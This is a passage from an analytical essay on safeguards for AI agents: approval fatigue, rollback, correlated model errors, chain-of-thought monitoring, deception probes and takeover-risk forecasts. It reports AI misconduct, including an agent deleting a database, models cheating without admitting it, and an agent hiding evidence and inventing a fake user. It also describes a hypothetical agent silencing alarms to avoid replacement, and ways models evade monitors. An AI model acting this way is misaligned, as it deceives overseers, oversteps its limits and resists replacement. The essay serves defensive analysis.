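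Their definition of an exact reversal has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must have the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. At PocketOS, Railway's off-site copies held the earlier state, but Crane could not restore it himself.

The classes are debatable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI assistant's help, he agreed with only 75 and thought 67 should be higher. The two men acknowledge this and call the ratings drafts. The disagreement suggests that listing irreversible actions may be harder than a company expects.

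Even a reversible action can be hard to undo once other people have made further changes. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions preserved both when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more later work builds on it. A company will learn more from rehearsing a rollback while people are using the system than from testing its backups when the system is quiet.

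Rollback can also help an agent finish its task. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved an agent's files and working memory at every step, so that an agent that got stuck could return to an earlier point with a note about what had failed. In tests on 82 engineering assignments, two OpenAI models each completed more assignments with rollback than when they carried on, started again, or had another model check each action for safety.

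However, the agent has to realise that it is stuck, so an agent that confidently deletes the wrong thing would have no reason to go back. The system also restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo a request to another company's service, such as the one the PocketOS agent used to delete the database.

Delays fill part of this gap. Railway's 48-hour wait lets a customer reverse a deletion on someone else's system. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it is a problem when a company has to remove something quickly, such as private data published by accident.

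### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests soon stop reading them, which weakens the seemingly obvious safeguard of asking a person before any irreversible action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Accepting so many could be sensible, since most commands are harmless.

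An experiment from the same summer is stronger evidence of fatigue. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked with its coding agent. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model judges each command, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

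Anthropic sells the automated check and published the results to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer protecting a real database. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 13.6%, but they don't easily explain why refusals fell as requests accumulated, although testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest.

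The automated check makes mistakes too. In earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because there were only 52 of these cases, the true miss rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

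Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocked actions would be harmless, because dangerous actions are rarer than false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the check would block about 40 harmless ones and, 83% of the time, the dangerous one. Only about one block in 50 would be justified, and a person who reviewed them all would have good reason to start approving actions without checking them. Anthropic partly avoids this by returning blocked actions to the agent, which looks for a safer route. A person steps in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

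Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo should reduce the number of requests, but perhaps not by much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nothing malicious had happened. Their rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run, compared with 1,895 times for a rule that asks before every change. Their rule also tracked whether an agent might be leaking data, which added some requests, and all the runs came from an older model.

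People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety. Still, a company might get more from its reviewers by showing them one plan an hour, with the irreversible steps marked, instead of fifty commands. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

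### Limiting how far an error spreads

A *rate limit* caps how much an agent can do in a given time. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata's warning that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by repeatedly acting on it. If an agent can delete only one disk an hour, an engineer who arrives after 20 minutes has one disk to restore, when there might otherwise have been fifty. Trading halts similarly restrict activity across a whole market.

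A rate limit wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost everything to a single command. A limit on each agent also wouldn't stop a thousand agents from each acting once, so a cloud provider worried about simultaneous restarts would need to limit the total across all agents. Rate limits do the most harm in an emergency, when an agent may have a good reason to restart a hundred machines.

*Staged release* keeps a faulty update from reaching every agent at once. The owner of the forty plants could install a new model at two of them, wait a month, and then move on to ten. If the new model mixed up the pumps during that month, the company could lose two turbines rather than forty. After its difficulties in the spring, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before it is released more widely.

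A trial finds only the faults that show up during it. If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean tasks, it could still fail about once in 100 tasks. A trial in April would miss a fault that appears only in a heatwave, however many tasks the agents completed. Staged release also leaves 38 plants with the old model's faults for longer, which is a serious drawback if the update fixes something dangerous.

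### Voting, and why models fail together

Engineers have long protected important systems with redundancy, so that one part can fail without bringing down the whole. The agencies' guidance applies this to agents by recommending that redundant agents check one another's outputs and that several agents agree before an action with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, it also recommends requiring a person's approval.

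Suppose three models each misdiagnose a pump fault 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. At least two of them would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, so a majority vote would remove most of the errors. If the three always failed on the same faults, the vote would still be wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third models would be a waste of money.

Most cases lie in between. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that a group is really worth:

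effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Adding more voters helps less and less, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3 in this case.

Measured correlations are often higher than 0.3. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The three models were worth about 1.2 votes under the formula.

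Using monitoring models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models as judges of other models' answers, and many companies monitor their agents the same way. Judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

A likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so the models can pick up the same misconceptions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found patterns consistent with this in the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same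 company. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and size. As models improve, they may therefore get worse at catching one another's mistakes, even though they make fewer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model on a test of Colombian law, with 84.3% of answers correct compared with 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but it was often outvoted because the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

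The average correlation between pairs of models can also hide how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 problems, so no vote among them could have chosen the right answer. That is 5.2% of the problems, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The test is no longer hard for the best models, so mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading may account for some of the 17. If the excess is real, a company that measured its models only in pairs would underestimate the chance that all of them miss the same fault.

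Some pairs of models seem to fail independently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks. In the forecasting study, the same two brands had a correlation of 0.74. The two studies used different versions and tasks, so a power company couldn't use either figure to predict how the two would do on pump alarms. It would have to test models on its own past faults and choose ones that failed on different faults.

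Voting still helps against random slips, especially if a single dissenting diagnosis is enough to call an engineer. This rule catches more errors than a majority vote, but it also leads to more calls at night.

A different kind of check can catch errors that all the models share, but adding a person to the automated check would have achieved little in Anthropic's experiment. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, which would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The tired testers and the model mostly missed the same commands. A temperature sensor that shuts down a turbine, like the protective devices on a power grid, shares no training with either, so it can catch errors that both miss.

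## Safeguards against hidden goals, and how the two sets compare

An independent temperature sensor would also stop the other hypothetical plant agent, which silenced a real alarm so that its owner would put off replacing the agent. A drift monitor might never flag that agent, because it behaved perfectly in drills and its misconduct followed no trend. Engineers have to look for deception to discover such a goal before the turbine overheats.

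Engineers can look for deception by reading what the model writes as it works, training classifiers on its internal activity, or comparing its conduct across situations. Each method works only if the deception leaves a trace where they look.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Most current models reason in writing before they answer or act. An overseer can search this text, called a *chain of thought*, for signs of a plan to mislead. Agents write far more than people can read, so the overseer is usually another model. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes such AI monitors as already common in companies, governments and outside research groups, and suggests that written reasoning may make cheating and hidden goals easier to detect.

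A model's written reasoning isn't always how it reached its answer. It can often answer an easy question without writing out any steps, so what it writes may be a justification added afterwards. On a hard question it may need the written steps to get to the answer, which makes them more trustworthy. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested this by giving hints to 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but stayed near the baseline when a hint took some computation to use. This is encouraging for catching elaborate plots, which presumably take planning, but less so for catching a single harmful command, which an agent could send without much thought.

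A model that could edit its reasoning at will would also be harder to monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that current frontier models were bad at this. When given instructions about how to write their reasoning, the models it tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, then continued to fail. OpenAI considered this good news for monitoring, but it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. It planned to keep publishing them as an early warning.

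By December, several properties that overseers rely on were weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body. Newer models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what they write when told to. In simulations where a monitor saw only the models' actions, newer models also got past it more often than earlier ones did.

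AISI's results don't mean that monitoring has stopped working. Models still found it hard to control their reasoning over very long stretches, and monitors caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. The researchers had told the models to do these things, so the tests don't measure how often a model would do them unprompted. But the trend is worrying, and so is its speed. In May, Jordan Taylor of AISI wrote in a personal post that oversight was "pretty decent" and could usually catch AI systems deliberately doing bad things. Seven months later, he was first author of the technical report behind the December findings. That report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes some of the properties as weakening "faster than we anticipated".

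Cheating doesn't always appear in the reasoning either. In tests that AISI published in July, every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat, often without writing about it, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. A monitor therefore needs to see an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Monitoring can still fail when the actions look ordinary and only the reasoning would reveal the problem, according to *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026).

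### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe, the small classifier that Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment relies on, doesn't depend on what the model writes. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, its activations. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, and the w's and b are values that researchers fit to labelled examples so that deceptive text scores higher than honest text. They then combine the scores for all the tokens in a response and flag the response if the combined score passes a threshold.

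In a well-known 2025 study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built several probes for deception. For one, they asked a model "Are you being deceptive?" with no other context, and used the difference between its activations for "Yes" and for "No" as the weights. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that they chose the probe's direction based on their results, and that it was the reverse of what one would expect. The probe may still be useful, but the reversal suggests that nobody quite knows what it detects.

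The same paper reports how three of the 2025 probes scored across a new set of tests. The probe trained on role-play ranged from 0.39 to 0.94, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe from 0.00 to 0.96, and the third from 0.17 to 0.86. The probe that scored lowest of the three on one test scored highest on another. An engineer who had seen only one of these tests could have badly misjudged how a probe would do elsewhere.

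As a remedy, the paper trains a new probe on elementary facts, such as where a city is or what a Spanish word means, in cases where the model's instructions conflict with the answer. This removes some of the misleading patterns that a probe might learn to detect instead of lying. But a false statement about a city is very different from a false log entry that keeps an agent in service.

### The shortage of good examples

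In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody can yet properly test a detector on strategic deception, the kind that matters most. They define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. Testing a detector requires transcripts that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They argue that suitable transcripts don't exist, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

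Some deception involves no strategy. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the opponent will think. One way to distinguish habit from strategy is to see what happens when the target is obviously sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit. Researchers can run similar experiments on a model, but they have to test each kind of behaviour before they can label it habit or strategy.

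Role-play makes labelling harder still. Models rarely deceive people in their normal role as assistants, so researchers often put them in a story that encourages it. In one widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own upright posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel, so it is unclear whether it was trying to fool anyone. Smith and his co-authors raise the same doubt about a scenario used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which a trading bot hides insider trading from its boss.

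A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had a very difficult time getting Gemini to say otherwise. A test that labelled this answer a lie would probably be mislabelling a sincere mistake.

Researchers could try to avoid this problem by labelling a transcript as deceptive only when the model writes that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues thought such labels were sound for the models of 2025, but this method would mislabel as honest any transcript in which a model deceives without writing that it intends to. A probe trained on these labels might learn to recognise talk about deception, which a monitor can already find by reading. Examples from the July 2026 break-in have the same limitation. The agents wrote down their plans to falsify records, so the labels are unusually clear, but they provide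 little evidence about agents that don't write down their plans.

Despite this argument, a probe trained on simple lies might work perfectly well on a schemer, as the paper acknowledges. That is hard to confirm, which matters because an operator needs some evidence that an alarm is reliable before shutting down a useful agent. The paper also notes that today's models may not deceive strategically in natural settings. If so, the shortage of examples is partly good news, though it leaves the detectors untested.

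### Comparing conduct across situations

Engineers could detect the invented schemer without a probe, because it silenced genuine alarms only when a long outage would postpone its replacement. They could run it through 100 simulated nights with a notice about the replacement in its files and 100 nights without. If it silenced genuine alarms on 12 nights with the notice and one night without, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The confused agent would mix up its pumps about equally often with or without the notice.

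This is probably the best way to distinguish an erratic agent from a scheming one, because it tests directly whether the harm depends on a goal. But the engineers have to guess which circumstance matters, and the agent has to behave in the simulation as it would at the plant. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings, warned in a November lecture that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In the experiments by Smith and his co-authors, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that the author of an honesty test was an AI safety or machine-learning researcher, but it seldom guessed this for prompts from real users.

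Realistic tests should help. A power company could replay recordings of real nights, changing only the notice. If the agent behaved differently in the replay than at the plant, the company would learn something from that too, though it couldn't be sure what caused the difference.

### The two sets side by side

| | Safeguards against erratic agents | Safeguards against hidden goals |
|---|---|---|
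| What they assume | The agent isn't trying to defeat them | The agent may know about them and adapt |
| What they watch | Unusual actions, disagreement between runs, and changes from a baseline | Written reasoning, internal activity, and changes in conduct between situations |
| What counts as an alarm | A rise above the baseline, or an attempt to exceed a fixed limit | Signs of an intent to mislead, or conduct that depends on who is watching |
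| Whether repeated sampling helps | Yes, if errors vary from run to run, but not if every run shares them | Only a little, unless the situation changes too |
| What a clean result proves | The failure rate is probably low in conditions like those tested | The detector found no deception that it could recognise in the situations tested |

The last row matters most to a company deciding whether to trust an agent. Suppose its engineers think there is a 1% chance that an agent is a schemer, and that each test has an independent 1% chance of exposing one. A schemer would get through 300 tests about 5% of the time, so a clean record would reduce the engineers' estimate from 1% to about 0.05%. But if a schemer would recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the estimate stays at 1% however many tests the agent passes. The value of a clean record therefore depends heavily on whether a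 schemer could recognise the tests, which the record itself can't show.

### How each set can miss the other's problem

*A deception detector can pass an agent that is about to delete a database by honest mistake.* The agent at PocketOS apparently believed that its command would affect only the test environment. If so, it was not deceiving anyone, and a perfect deception detector should not have flagged it. Smith and his co-authors deliberately exclude honest mistakes from what a detector should catch. A monitor that checked the agent's reasoning for errors as well as dishonesty might have caught the unchecked guess, if the agent wrote it down and the monitor could respond before the command was sent. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whether or not a monitor caught the guess.

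*A drift monitor can pass an agent that behaves steadily while it waits to act on a hidden goal.* Its baseline would be clean because the agent had done nothing wrong yet. The monitor would also miss an agent whose behaviour was bad from the start, because it detects only change. Comparing an agent's conduct across situations and limiting what any agent can do in a single step are better safeguards here.

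*Tolerance of random error can help a schemer hide.* If a company expects 100 harmless slips a year and dismisses them all as random, one deliberate act will look like the 101st. A reviewer who examines ten of the 101 at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing the deliberate one. The company can do better by checking whom the errors benefit. Random slips should be about as likely to bring an agent's replacement forward as to delay it. If 20 slips changed the replacement date and 17 of them delayed it, chance alone would produce at least 17 delays only about once in 800 times.

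Engineers would have to choose in advance which motives to look for, because anyone who checks enough of them will find one that seems to fit. A lopsided result also doesn't prove that the agent has a hidden goal. An agent graded on how many alarms remain open would make errors that favour closing them, and a faulty sensor could push every error in one direction. But investigators could use the result to decide which errors to examine first.

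*Treating every slip as a plot can overwhelm investigators.* If each slip took half a day to investigate, one person would need about two years to get through 1,000 of them. After finding hundreds of innocent explanations in a row, investigators would probably start to expect them, much as the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped refusing dangerous commands.

Sorting the incidents can keep the work manageable. Software could rerun each incident from its saved starting point and refer it to human investigators if it recurs, if it depends on a circumstance such as a notice that the agent will be replaced, or if it involves altered records. People should still investigate a random sample of the rest, because a scheming agent might not repeat its act in a rerun. Any incident that could have caused a catastrophe deserves a full investigation, whatever its apparent cause.

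### Measures that help with both

Several safeguards work without anyone knowing why an agent went wrong. *Narrow access* limits what an agent can break or seize, whether it is confused or scheming. *Reversibility*, through delays and separate backups, lets people repair the damage in either case. *Independent logs* show what happened even if the agent omits or falsifies it in its own report. *Incident investigation* can identify the cause and therefore the right remedy.

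Monitoring can also serve both purposes if its designers intend it to. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes among the things a monitor should detect, alongside unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. A company that already uses a model to check its agents' reasoning for lies could also use it to look for unchecked assumptions, at little extra cost.

AISI had to apply some of these measures to itself. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind, and by October had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI could make these changes without first deciding whether the agents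 had been confused, over-eager or scheming.

A safeguard used against both erratic agents and schemers still has to be stronger to stop a schemer. An erratic agent will rarely happen upon a backup server that accepts its password, but a schemer might look for one. Backups should therefore need credentials that no agent can reach, and logs should go to a system that agents can't write to. Delays are more useful against accidents, because a mistaken deletion is usually obvious within 48 hours and a schemer's concealed change may not be. Shah and colleagues claim that defences against an adversary also stop accidents. This is mostly right for these measures, but defences designed only for accidents may not stop an adversary.

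Investigators also need to be able to test their explanations, which METR's team could not do after the July attack. A developer could keep an isolated copy of any model involved in a serious incident, along with the information each agent had when it acted, so that investigators could rerun the decision and change one circumstance at a time.

These measures have become more common since the summer, but Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. AI companies moved quickly to lock down their tests, she writes, but they can't contain a problem they haven't detected. That is a good argument against relying on containment alone, but a weaker one for putting detection first, since a limit on access works even when nobody has seen the problem, and the best detectors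 have not yet been convincingly tested.

### Where the next effort should go

Hägele and colleagues would give more weight to research on reward hacking and badly specified goals. Although their paper emphasizes inconsistent errors, this recommendation is more about fixing what training rewards than about monitoring for drift.

Christiano gave a much more urgent warning in his November lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. A week later he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A steady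 10% a year would add up to about 27% over three years, so his three-year estimate implies that the risk rises, or that it starts higher when developers race without precautions.

These figures are one expert's judgement, not experimental results. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. His warning is harder to dismiss because he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He also has more recent evidence than the Hot Mess study, whose models date from 2025.

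One of his examples came from an AISI evaluation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes how a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then met resistance from the project's maintainer. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and invented a user to argue that its request was reasonable. The July agents mostly tried to fool an automated grader, but this one set out to deceive a person. Because it was still trying to complete its assigned challenge, the case is stronger evidence of an ability to scheme than of a hidden goal.

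Despite their different forecasts, both sides, including Christiano, start from training that rewards high scores and models that learn to game the grading. They disagree about where this leads. If score-seeking stays confined to the task, better objectives and tighter limits may be enough. If it grows into a lasting effort to control whoever sets the score, developers will need detectors that work on systems trying to evade them, possibly soon. The Hot Mess measurements can't settle this disagreement because they don't show whether a model's worst errors are random or consistent.

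The best use of the next dollar depends on how much risk it would remove, so a high risk of takeover doesn't automatically favor spending it on deception detection. Suppose a takeover would be 1,000 times as bad as a blackout lasting weeks, and that the yearly chances are 0.1% and 5%. The takeover then accounts for 20 times as much expected harm. But if a given sum could cut either the blackout risk by a fifth or the takeover risk by a thousandth, spending it on the blackout risk would prevent ten times as much harm. These numbers are invented, and a higher estimate of what detection research can achieve could reverse the answer. The argument by Smith and his co-authors matters to funders as well as researchers, because nobody can tell how much risk a detector removes without being able to tell whether it works.

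Christiano's immediate priority, which falls outside both sets of safeguards, is for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He thinks that protection would take at least months, and possibly a year, to put in place. Otherwise, he argues, a company that later slowed down for safety could lose its lead to whoever had stolen its methods. He acknowledges that few people share this view.

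The right priority also depends on who is spending the money. A power company that rents a model usually can't read its activations or change how it was trained, but it can restrict the agent's credentials, keep its own logs and practise restoring power by hand. Those steps are worth taking whichever forecast is right. Only the developer can repair a bad objective, because it controls the model and its training. Outside researchers also need the developer's cooperation to test a probe on its best models. The dispute between the two forecasts therefore mainly affects what developers and research funders should do next.
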